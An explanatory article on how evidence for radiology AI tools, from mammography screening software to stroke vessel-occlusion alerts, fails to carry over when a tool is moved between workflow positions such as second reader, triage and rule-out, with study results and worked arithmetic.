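# Validation failure when an AI tool moves to a different position in the workflow

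## The positions an imaging tool can take in a reading workflow

Image-analysis software for radiology takes a scan and returns a score for how likely the scan is to show disease, often with marks on the suspicious areas. A hospital or screening programme can use that output at several points between the scan and the letter to the patient. The point where a tool is used is its position, which determines who sees the output and who can still catch its errors. Makers and researchers usually test a tool in one position. A clinic that later moves it to another may assume that the test results still apply.

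Validation failure means that evidence from a tool's old position in the workflow doesn't support its use in the new one. The tool may still perform well in the new position, as tools did in several studies.

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from breast screening. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations and grouped them by what the software did in the workflow.

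### Who reads a mammogram without software

A screening mammogram is a set of X-ray images, normally two views of each breast, used to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist usually makes this decision alone, which is called single reading. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes the European standard as double reading with arbitration, in which two people read the images and a third settles any disagreement. Some programmes use a panel instead of a third reader.

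Programmes vary in how closely they follow that definition. The two readings are supposed to be independent, but in the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion. In most organised European programmes, scans that both readers score as positive usually also go to consensus or arbitration, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

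In double reading, a second radiologist finds cancers that the first one missed. Radiology Business reported on an analysis, led by Sian Taylor-Phillips, of more than 7,000 screen-detected cancers, over 8 percent of which were spotted only by the second radiologist. These cancers tended to be smaller and lower grade, so some of them may never have caused harm. Compared with single reading, double reading raises the number of women called back if nobody arbitrates disagreements and lowers it if somebody does, according to studies cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

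Even when every reader is a person, the same radiologist could affect recalls differently depending on their position in the workflow. According to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, a second reader who reviews only the scans called normal will probably increase recalls, while one who reviews only the abnormal scans will probably reduce them.

### The same mammogram in five positions

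If the mammogram contains a small cancer and the software gives it a low score, what happens to the woman depends on where in the workflow the software is used.

A second reader (or add-on) is a tool that humans consult after they have read the scan, to catch what they missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version used in GEMINI, a study in one UK region. The software processed the mammograms of 10,889 women, but staff saw its output only for the 1,345 scans that it flagged and double reading had not recalled. Human arbiters reviewed those scans, called back 55 women and found 11 more cancers. If the software gave a cancer a low score, the scan still went through ordinary double reading, so the miss left the woman no worse off than she would have been without the software.

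As a concurrent aid, the software shows its marks and scores to the radiologist during the reading, and they affect the result only through the radiologist's judgment. A small cancer that the software fails to mark is still visible on the screen, and the radiologist may well find it, but the missing mark is part of the information the radiologist uses.

In reader replacement, the software receives the same images as a human reader, and its output counts as one of the two votes in double reading. If the software misses a cancer but the remaining human reader recalls the woman, the votes disagree and the scan normally goes to arbitration, where people look at it again. If the human reader also misses the cancer, both votes are negative and the case closes, whereas under ordinary double reading a second person would have had a chance to find it.

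In triage, the software scores each scan before anyone opens it. Someone still reads every scan, but the score determines when, or how many people read it. If a woman with a small cancer gets a low score, she may wait longer for a reading, or one person may read her scan instead of two.

In rule-out, no radiologist reads the scans that the software scores below a chosen threshold, and the woman gets a normal result. If she does have cancer, it is found when she develops symptoms or at her next screen. In *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening*, Lancaster, Heuvelmans and Oudkerk (2022) describe a similar arrangement for lung scans, called "first reader", in which the radiologist reviews only the nodules that the software has picked out. They regard it as the best arrangement for saving work, but also the one that needs the highest accuracy, because nobody checks for nodules the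 software missed.

A tool's position depends on the workflow it enters. When one radiologist reads with software, the software is an addition in an American clinic that used to have one radiologist, but it replaces one of the readers in a European programme that used to have two. A British trial published in 2008 compared the two European options in 28,204 women, using an older generation of detection software. As summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, while recalls were somewhat higher with the software (3.9 against 3.4 percent). This is a respectable result for the software, but it comes from experienced readers using that particular product, and incomplete follow-up weakens the estimates of cancers missed in each arm.

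The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* make the same distinction. As of July 2026, they suggest using AI to support double reading, but suggest not replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Both recommendations are conditional and based on very low-certainty evidence.

### Two meanings of "triage"

The word "triage" covers at least two arrangements with different risks, and a good deal of confusion comes from using it without saying which.

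A prioritisation tool changes the order in which radiologists read scans. In the workflow modelled in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, scans the software marks as positive get a flag or move up the reading list, and the radiologist reads them before the negative ones. Every scan still gets a human reading, but if the software misses a finding, that reading is delayed while other scans move ahead. The delay can matter a great deal in emergency care. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment for bleeding in the brain in which the median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19.

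Allocation changes how many people read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial, as Sossavi and colleagues describe it, used a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the software's marks visible from a score of 8 upwards. If a scan with cancer scored below 8, it therefore had one human reading instead of two, and that radiologist saw no marks. The relevant outcomes are the cancers found and missed, because waiting times would not measure the risk of missing a cancer.

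Many authors use "triage" even more broadly. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses "triage" and "rule-out" interchangeably. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* discusses tools that prioritise patients and supports the discussion with a simulation in which no radiologist reads the normal scans. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, "double reader triage" means that the software replaces the second human reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall. So a statement that a tool "works for triage" doesn't specify whether two people, one person or nobody will look at a low-scoring scan.

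The ambiguity also affects pooled numbers. Sossavi and colleagues report unchanged cancer detection and 11 percent fewer recalls for their triage group. Four of the five studies in that group were retrospective simulations in which the software dismissed low-scoring scans without any human reading. The fifth was MASAI, in which a human read every scan. An average over the five describes neither arrangement well. Detection also held steady partly because the studies set their thresholds to preserve it.

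### The basic measures

Bernstein and colleagues give counts for 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre, read by radiologists without AI triage. They followed each case for at least 12 months.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 716 | 9,176 | 9,892 |
| Not recalled | 148 | 104,189 | 104,337 |
| Total | 864 | 113,365 | 114,229 |

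Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 716 of 864, or 83 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 104,189 of 113,365, or 92 percent. The recall rate is the share of all women screened who are called back, here 9,892 of 114,229, or 8.7 percent. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 6.3.

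The 148 cancers in the second row are interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. An interval cancer does not imply that a radiologist made a mistake. When experts review the earlier mammogram knowing where the cancer later appeared, they can see it in only about 20 to 25 percent of cases, according to the reviews cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Reported sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. The UK invites women every three years, so its interval cancers have three years to appear. A programme that counts them for only 12 months will tend to report a higher sensitivity from the same quality of reading.

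Recall and detection rates are available within weeks or months, once the women called back have had their tests. Sensitivity cannot be calculated until the interval cancers have been diagnosed. Many studies of AI in screening therefore report detection rates but leave sensitivity uncertain. Only seven of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled linked negative screens to a cancer registry. A detection rate also depends on which women attend screening. The Scottish service recalled 4.4 percent of women and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000. Both figures look better than the American ones, but ages and screening intervals may differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of double reading.

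Imaging software returns a score on a continuous scale, and somebody has to choose the threshold (or operating point) above which the score counts as positive. Bernstein and colleagues tested Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk, at two thresholds on the same mammograms. At 0.20, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flagged) was 74 percent and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it left unflagged) was 75 percent. At 0.05, sensitivity was 94 percent and specificity was 36 percent, calculated from their counts. A sensitivity figure is therefore incomplete without its threshold, and a tool that changes position often needs a new threshold.

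### Three roles, and a study design for each

Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) argued in *Comparative accuracy* that researchers should decide what a new test is for before they design the study. They distinguished three roles. A replacement takes over from an existing test. A triage test comes before the existing test, and only patients with a particular triage result go on to have the existing test. Their example is the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist used to decide which patients can skip an X-ray because their result is negative. An add-on comes after the existing tests, as when doctors use an expensive PET scan only for cancer patients in whom conventional imaging found no distant spread.

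The second reader is an add-on in this scheme and reader replacement is a replacement. Their "triage" is closest to rule-out, because some patients skip the existing test altogether. Prioritisation fits none of the three, since everyone still gets the existing test. A concurrent aid is an awkward case too: the radiologist forms one judgement with the marks in view, so there is no separate human result to compare it with. (*Targeted test evaluation*, a later development of the scheme, adds a fourth role for tests that open a pathway where none existed, such as a new screening programme.)

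The argument is that a new test matters to patients through its effect on the accuracy of the whole pathway. Only some patients can contribute to that effect, and the test's role determines which ones. A study can therefore save effort by checking the true disease status of only those patients.

An add-on test changes care only for patients whom the existing tests cleared and the new test flags. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting patients with negative results on the existing tests and verifying disease status only in those who are positive on the new one. This gives the number of extra cancers found and the number of extra false alarms, which are the only results an add-on study needs. For a triage test, the patients at risk are those whom the new test clears and the existing test would have flagged, so it is efficient to verify disease status in them instead.

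These two groups have no patients in common, so an efficient add-on study contains no information about the people who would be harmed if the same test moved to the front. Software might find a few cancers that radiologists overlook but miss half of the ones they catch. It would be useful as a second reader. If it were used for rule-out instead, patients whose cancers radiologists would have caught would be wrongly cleared, and the add-on data could not reveal this serious risk. A larger sample would not help, because the study design excludes those patients.

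A broader design can avoid this problem. In GEMINI the software ran on every scan in the evaluation, including those with cancers that the humans caught unaided, so the data included the patients needed to model other workflows. De Vries and colleagues modelled 17. In one, the software used its most specific threshold and replaced the second human whenever it agreed with the first. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent and missed one cancer that double reading had found. In another, the software used a more sensitive threshold and replaced the second human only when neither it nor the first human recommended recall. This cut the workload by 37 percent and missed none of the cancers that double reading had found. These results are simulated and assume that people would read in the same way after the change.

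Bossuyt and colleagues also observed that a test's role can change. They noted that cost kept PET as an add-on test at most centres, while some had already moved it to the beginning of the pathway. The accuracy a test needs depends on its role. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that a triage test for ruling out disease needs very high sensitivity, while a test meant mainly to confirm disease needs very high specificity. Sensitivity and specificity can also change, even at a fixed threshold. Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, stress that accuracy is not a fixed property of a test and may depend on earlier testing. Cancers that two radiologists have already missed are presumably harder to see than cancers in general, so using a tool only on the remaining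 cases is a different task from using it on all cases.

### Reader studies and standalone tests

Much of the evidence for imaging AI comes from two kinds of experiment. In a reader study, the same clinicians read a fixed set of cases with and without the tool, and researchers score the clinicians' decisions. A standalone test compares the software's output with the truth and involves no human decision.

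Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, report results from a reader study and a standalone test of one commercial mammography model. In the reader study, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83 to 86 percent with the tool, and their specificity rose from 77 to 79 percent. In the standalone test, the model, without access to the women's earlier mammograms, outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists across nine datasets.

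Both results are good, but neither can substitute for the other. Radiologists achieved the 86 percent while using the tool. A cancer that the software missed but the radiologist found counted as a success in the reader study, so the figure can't be used to work out how often the software alone would have missed cancers. The standalone result measures the software's own misses, but not how radiologists respond to its wrong marks or whether they miss the same cancers as the software. The overlap in misses determines how much the two gain from working together.

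The result of a standalone comparison can also depend on its setting. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a systematic review that used the area under the curve, which measures how reliably a reader or model ranks a scan with cancer above one without (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 on standard mammograms in reader studies. AI performed about as well as the radiologists when it was compared with their original readings of consecutive women in real screening programmes.

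A reader study most closely matches use as a concurrent aid. A standalone test resembles rule-out, but only loosely, because rule-out removes humans from the low-scoring scans only. Sossavi and colleagues left the AI-only results out of their pooled analysis because they have "no direct clinical analogue". The software will return the same score for the same image in any position, but the patients, the threshold, the people who see the score and the consequences of a miss may differ. A test result from one position may therefore not fully apply to another.

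## Cases in which tools were used outside the position they were tested for

People can move an imaging tool out of its tested position by accident or on purpose. The US regulator and American radiologists warned that hospital teams might be treating stroke prioritisation software as a diagnostic tool, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Researchers deliberately tested breast and chest software outside its authorised use and published the results. Older detection software for mammograms is more puzzling because its official position never changed, yet its results were still disappointing.

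All of these cases involve a device's intended use, which is the purpose, users and workflow position its maker had it authorised for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices. Doctors there can generally use an authorised device in other ways, which is called off-label use.

### Stroke software cleared for prioritisation

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can often remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy), but brain cells die while the patient waits. Several companies therefore sell software that analyses the CT scan and alerts the stroke team almost immediately if it detects a possible blockage. The FDA cleared this software for prioritisation only, so a physician trained in imaging still has to read every scan.

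The makers' statements of intended use restrict how clinicians may use these tools. According to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, an entry in an online collection of FDA device records, the product analyses only the end of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. It sends compressed preview images to phones, and clinicians should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis". Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*, the entry for a competing product, also limits use to notification and makes clinicians responsible for viewing the full images.

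In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know the software's limits. The FDA reminded them that the software cannot rule out a blockage, so an unflagged scan may still contain one, and that some products do not evaluate every vessel. Using the software for diagnosis could lead to delayed or missed diagnoses, which could cause injury or death. The letter does not state how many hospitals had misunderstood the tools or describe any injured patients.

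The American College of Radiology (2023) explained how a tool might end up in a different position in the workflow without anyone deciding to move it. The software's output usually goes through the manufacturer's app to the phones of the people who make treatment decisions. They may see it before a radiologist has checked it, and the app carries little or no warning that the result is for triage only. Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, added that tracing tiny branching vessels through a stack of images is hard to do on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. Stroke specialists know these vessels well, but they may not examine CT images as closely as a radiologist does, and they have very little time.

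Suppose a patient has a blockage in a branch that the software does not cover. If the hospital uses the software only to prioritise scans, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist can still find the blockage. If the stroke team treats the missing alert as a negative result, it may stand down or decide against sending the patient to a hospital that performs thrombectomy. A radiologist's report may correct the mistake later, but treatment will have been delayed.

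There were also commercial reasons to skip the radiologist. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence aided vessel occlusion detection in acute stroke*, a health technology assessment, notes that some vendors claimed AI could shorten the time to treatment, especially when hospitals bypassed the radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*, use of the software was also growing, partly because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was set to pay extra for it under a 2020 decision.

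### What the software missed in two hospitals

In July 2023 the FDA added a study to its letter. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst et al., 2023) evaluated two FDA-cleared products, each at a different stroke centre. It compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for consecutive CT scans of blood vessels in "code stroke" patients, those for whom the hospital had raised a stroke alarm.

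| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 | 20 |
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity, internal carotid artery and first segment of the middle cerebral artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity, second segment of the middle cerebral artery also included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity, all proximal vessel segments included | 59.9% | 59.4% |

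In the largest vessels, the product at hospital B did slightly better than its maker had reported, while the one at hospital A did worse. Specificity in those vessels followed the same pattern. It was 97.9 percent at hospital B, compared with the maker's 89.6 percent, and 91.9 percent at hospital A, compared with the maker's 95.6 percent. The main problem was in the other vessels. When Kunst and colleagues counted blockages in all the proximal segments, both products missed about four in ten.

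A miss rate of 40 percent is tolerable in a tool that only reorders a queue, but it would be alarming in one that decides who needs no further attention. The maker of hospital B's product had not specified which vessel segments its accuracy figure covered, so users could not have told from that figure what an unflagged scan meant. At hospital A, the software also returned no result for 11 percent of scans, and a team that treated the absence of an alert as a negative result could easily have misread those scans too.

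The study used the original radiology report as the reference standard, so a blockage that the radiologist overlooked counted as absent. It recorded the software's output but not what the stroke teams did with it, so it shows how dangerous it would have been to rule out blockages with these products, without showing that either hospital did so.

*Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a later multi-centre evaluation in which sensitivity was 69.2 percent for the second segment of the middle cerebral artery and above 87.3 percent for the first. Accuracy also varies between products. In DUEL, a comparison of two products, RapidAI's software identified 98 percent of large vessel occlusions and Viz.ai's identified 74 percent, according to NeurologyLive's *RapidAI Outperforms VizAI in Detecting Large Vessel Occlusion*. The published version covers 1,589 consecutive code strokes,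 according to *DUEL study published in AJNR*, a page from RapidAI, whose product performed better. Even a hospital that wanted to use "stroke AI" for rule-out would need to check which product another hospital's results came from before relying on them.

There is much less evidence on how clinicians respond to a negative result. *CATalyze-AI*, a prospective study, followed the introduction of a triage tool in a network where smaller hospitals transfer stroke patients to a central one. The tool analysed plain CT scans and, where available, scans of the blood vessels. Of 69 patients rated as having a low probability of a blockage on plain CT, 20 later had a thrombectomy, as did 14 of 54 rated low on vessel scans. These proportions are not general miss rates, because they depend on which patients the study enrolled and some patients may have had blockages that the software was not built to find.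 But doctors in this network evidently did not treat a low score as ruling out a blockage. The tool also did not shorten the time taken to decide on transfers.

### How common drift is

Nobody knows how often hospitals use imaging AI outside its intended position. For stroke software, there are credible warnings and a plausible mechanism, but no count of cases. The FDA wrote that providers "may not be aware" of the intended use, the American College of Radiology referred to "some practice settings" without naming any, and Bansal described over-reliance only as a possibility. A 2025 review for stroke specialists, *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, found a "surprising lack of information" on who uses the software and how it performs in unbiased real-world settings.

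Surveys have mostly not measured how often tools are used outside the position they were tested for. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that, of American hospitals that used AI for imaging in 2022, 54 percent said they used only FDA-cleared products, 3 percent used only tools they had built themselves, 8 percent used both, and 35 percent did not specify. The 54 percent would include a hospital that used only cleared products, even if it used a prioritisation tool to make diagnoses.

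Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap. The FDA invites voluntary reports and requires some from manufacturers and hospitals, but people have little reason to file one when a tool's use drifts without harming anyone. If a patient is harmed, the drift will be reported only if somebody realises that the lack of a flag from the software influenced the decision.

Makers can also blur a tool's position in the workflow. Aidoc, the maker of a triage tool for bleeding in the brain, objected when a study found that the tool had improved neither radiologists' accuracy nor their turnaround times. In Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, a company vice president said that AI's primary role is often that of a "safety net" for cases that might be missed. Catching those cases is the job of a second reader, and evidence that a tool reorders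 a queue well doesn't establish that it can do that job. The statement doesn't prove misuse, but a hospital that buys a triage tool on this understanding may well expect the wrong thing from it.

### Researchers who moved tools on purpose

Deliberate reuse is much better documented. One example is Transpara, a mammography product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The company's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) gives the intended use as "a concurrent reading aid for physicians interpreting screening" exams and says that nobody should base decisions about patients solely on Transpara's analysis. It describes autonomous and rule-out uses as investigational. Neither the FDA clearance nor the European certificate covers them.

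Researchers have nonetheless studied Transpara in several other positions. Elhakim and colleagues in Denmark simulated it as a replacement for human readers, and the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested it for rule-out. ScreenPoint's statement appears at the foot of an article about AITIC that opens with the claim that AI can cut workload by replacing the second reader in double reading. The two can be reconciled, since research findings are different from authorised uses, but a busy screening manager might remember only the opening claim.

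In another case, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested an AI tool off label for ruling out disease on chest X-rays, using consecutive X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. They wanted to know how many unremarkable X-rays the tool could clear without increasing diagnostic errors. Gotkine (2024) reported in *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* that the tool could exclude disease with a rate of critical misses equal to or lower than that of radiologists. The result is encouraging, and the researchers obtained it by testing the tool directly in its new position.

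These researchers knew that they were changing the tool's position, chose outcomes that fitted the new one, and could compare the tool's decisions with those of human readers. This is the important difference from drift, in which a hospital has none of this information and may not realise that it needs any.

Software can also be tested alone and then considered as an aid. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new technologies, wanted to compare stroke scans reviewed with AI assistance against usual care. NICE's *Diagnostics assessment report* included 22 studies, but none evaluated the software in the way the assessment specified. The software alone had a high estimated sensitivity of 95.4 percent for blockages in the large arteries at the front of the brain, but a standalone result can't replace a test of assisted reading.

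### Mammography software whose official position never changed

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas of the image. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technological review, the FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing any marks, and told them not to disregard their own findings when the software hadn't marked them. CAD was therefore a second reader, and the same radiologist read the scan before and after seeing its output.

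Early results looked excellent. The review cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21 percent of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77 percent. In a prospective study by Freer and Ulissey, CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5 percent, while recalls rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. The software found 40 of the 49 lesions and the radiologist found 41, and the benefit came from the lesions that only the software caught.

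Medicare increased its payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74 percent of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD was also popular because manufacturers built it into digital equipment and its marks comforted radiologists, perhaps misleadingly, according to an editorial by the biostatistician Donald Berry, excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*.

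Three large studies then examined CAD in ordinary American practice. All three used data from the same federally funded network of mammography registries, so they are not fully independent. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without CAD first, then with it.

| Study | Mammograms | Specificity | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, 2007 | 429,345, from 1998–2002 | 90.2%, 87.2% | 10.1%, 13.2% | 80.4%, 84.0% (not significant) |
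| Fenton's team, 2011 | 1.6 million on film, from 1998–2006 | 91.9%, 91.4% | 8.4%, 8.9% | no significant change |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 625,625 digital, from 2003–2009 | 91.4%, 91.6% | 9.1%, 8.7% | 87.3%, 85.3% (not significant) |

The first study, led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, compared results before and after seven facilities adopted CAD. Biopsies rose by 19.7 percent (Imaging Technology News, 2007), while the number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed. The second study was much larger, with 25 adopting facilities, and found much less harm. Specificity fell by half a percentage point, according to NEJM Clinician, with no significant gain in cancer detection.

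Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. With CAD, they found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), a very early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancer. Most worrying, the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways had lower sensitivity with CAD (83.3 percent) than without it (89.6 percent).

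### Reading habits, weak software and digital images

One explanation is that radiologists did not use CAD in the position its label described. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*, suggested that a busy radiologist might do "a cursory read", look at the marks and only then make the real decision. CAD would then have been almost a concurrent aid, used without the careful first reading that was supposed to catch whatever the software missed.

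Some evidence suggests that radiologists read less carefully with CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, at least for lesions without calcifications. The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists would also be consistent with less careful reading. But Lehman and colleagues also cite another large reader study that found no influence of CAD on radiologists' interpretations. The 107 radiologists were a subgroup, the estimate is imprecise, and half of them used CAD for at least 93 percent of their readings, so their unaided readings may have come from unusual sites or patients. Most importantly, none of the three studies recorded the order in which radiologists looked at the images and the marks. Nishikawa said that one could not tell from the published literature how often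 cursory reading happened.

The software was also weak, mainly because it marked so much. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. People who dismiss thousands of marks will dismiss some correct ones. In a University of Chicago study of 300 cases, 66 with cancer, radiologists rejected 70 percent of the correct marks (*Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, Diagnostic Imaging). Radiologists can reject correct marks even when they use the software exactly as its label directs.

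In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. CAD marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 and averaged 2.8 marks per case. Even so, the radiologists identified cancer in 42 percent of their readings of the cancer cases with CAD, compared with 32 percent without it. They also wrongly recalled more of the healthy cases with CAD (24 percent, compared with 17 percent without it).

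The British trial, which found one reader with CAD about as good as two readers, is stronger evidence that weak software cannot be the whole explanation. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that most of the women had both kinds of reading, so the comparison used the same mammograms. If two readers find more cancers than one, CAD must have helped the single reader in this trial. The readers followed a study protocol and may have been more vigilant than radiologists in a busy American clinic. An American study by Gromet, described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, also found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with few extra recalls, but it is less convincing because it relied on historical controls.

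Converting film to digital images explains little of why CAD showed no benefit. Fenton's team acknowledged in 2011 that clinics had to digitise film mammograms before CAD could analyse them, and that this might add noise, but Lehman and colleagues later studied only digital mammograms and also found no benefit. Inexperience is not a good explanation either. Ferris Hall, a radiologist, criticised the 2007 study in an editorial for not assessing how long radiologists needed to adjust to CAD, but when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with the software, their results did not change.

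Too many false marks could explain most of the missing benefit even if the software's position in the workflow had not changed, but they don't so easily explain a loss of sensitivity. A radiologist who reads the scan fully and then ignores every mark should find as many cancers as without the software. If the drop among the 107 radiologists is real, and not due to which scans they read without CAD, then the software probably changed how they read scans before seeing its marks. The label still described CAD as a second reader, but radiologists may no longer have been doing the full first reading that this role requires.

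## Why the same accuracy helps in one position and harms in another

When a tool changes position, the rule for combining its output with the radiologist's judgment changes too. When the tool is a second reader, the programme finds a cancer if either the radiologist or the tool flags it. When the tool is used for rule-out, the radiologist reads only the scans it has flagged, so the programme finds a cancer only if both flag it. The same scores can therefore increase the number of cancers found in one position and reduce it in the other.

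### The arithmetic of "either" and "both"

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give formulas for both rules. If Se stands for sensitivity, the formula for a second reader is:

Se(either) = Se(human) + Se(tool) − P(both flag)

P(both flag) is the share of cancers that the human and the tool both flag. Adding the two sensitivities counts those cancers twice, so the formula subtracts them once. For rule-out, the cancers that both flag are the only ones the programme finds:

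Se(both) = P(both flag) = Se(human) × Se(tool) + c

Here c is the covariance between the human's and the tool's detections among women with cancer. It is zero if the tool is equally likely to find cancers the human found and cancers the human missed, and positive if the two tend to find and miss the same cancers. This tendency is called conditional dependence because it has to be measured separately among women with and without cancer.

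Suppose 20,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. The radiologist and the tool each find 80 of the cancers and miss 20, and 12 of the cancers they miss are the same.

| | Tool flags | Tool misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Human misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The radiologist working alone finds 80 cancers. With the tool as an add-on, the programme finds 88, because only the tool flags 8 of them. With the tool used for rule-out at the same threshold, it finds 72, because nobody reads the scans of the 8 women whose cancers only the radiologist would have caught. The covariance is 0.72 − 0.64, or 0.08.

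These results depend heavily on the overlap, even if the human and the tool still find 80 cancers each.

| Overlap in misses | Cancers that both miss | Found with add-on | Found with rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 4 | 96 | 64 |
| Partly shared misses | 12 | 88 | 72 |
| Identical misses | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The last two columns always add up to 160, the sum of what the human and the tool find separately. Each extra cancer that both flag therefore lowers the add-on total by one and raises the rule-out total by one. A hospital looking for a second reader wants software that catches what its radiologists miss. Among equally accurate tools, however, the hospital would miss the most cancers if it later used that software for rule-out.

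Even a more accurate rule-out tool can't find more cancers than the human would have found alone, provided that the human reads the remaining scans as before. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that most simulations of rule-out make this assumption, so sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall in them. They illustrate this with published results for 26,540 American mammograms. When the software ruled out half of the scans, sensitivity fell from 90.6 percent for radiologists alone to 82.7 percent, and specificity rose from 93.5 percent to 96.0 percent. A programme can limit the loss of sensitivity by lowering the rule-out threshold so that the software clears fewer scans.

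### False alarms among healthy women

The same two rules apply to false alarms, but here a smaller number is better. Suppose the radiologist wrongly flags 4 percent of the 19,900 healthy women in the example (796), the tool wrongly flags 6 percent (1,194), and these two groups share 199 women, or 1 percent of the total. With the add-on, the programme recalls 796 + 1,194 − 199 = 1,791 healthy women. With rule-out, it recalls only 199. Compared with the radiologist alone, the add-on finds 8 more cancers but raises 995 more false alarms, while rule-out misses 8 more cancers but avoids 597 false alarms.

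The add-on figure assumes that the programme recalls every woman the tool flags. If people review the flagged scans first, as they did in GEMINI, they can dismiss many false alarms, but they may also dismiss some cancers.

Whether either change is an improvement depends on how many false alarms finding one cancer is worth. Fan and colleagues use an earlier estimate that American screening treats finding a cancer as 162 times as important as correctly clearing a healthy woman. At that ratio, finding 8 cancers is worth up to 1,296 false alarms. The add-on is an improvement because it adds only 995, but rule-out is not, because the 597 false alarms it avoids don't make up for the cancers it misses. For European double reading, Fan and colleagues estimated a ratio of 111, which lowers the limit to 888 false alarms. Both the add-on and rule-out then do worse than the radiologist alone.

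Both ratios are uncertain because they are based on radiologists' existing recall decisions, on the assumption that these strike the right balance. They also don't account for saved work, which is the main reason to consider rule-out. In the example, the radiologist would read 1,274 scans instead of 20,000.

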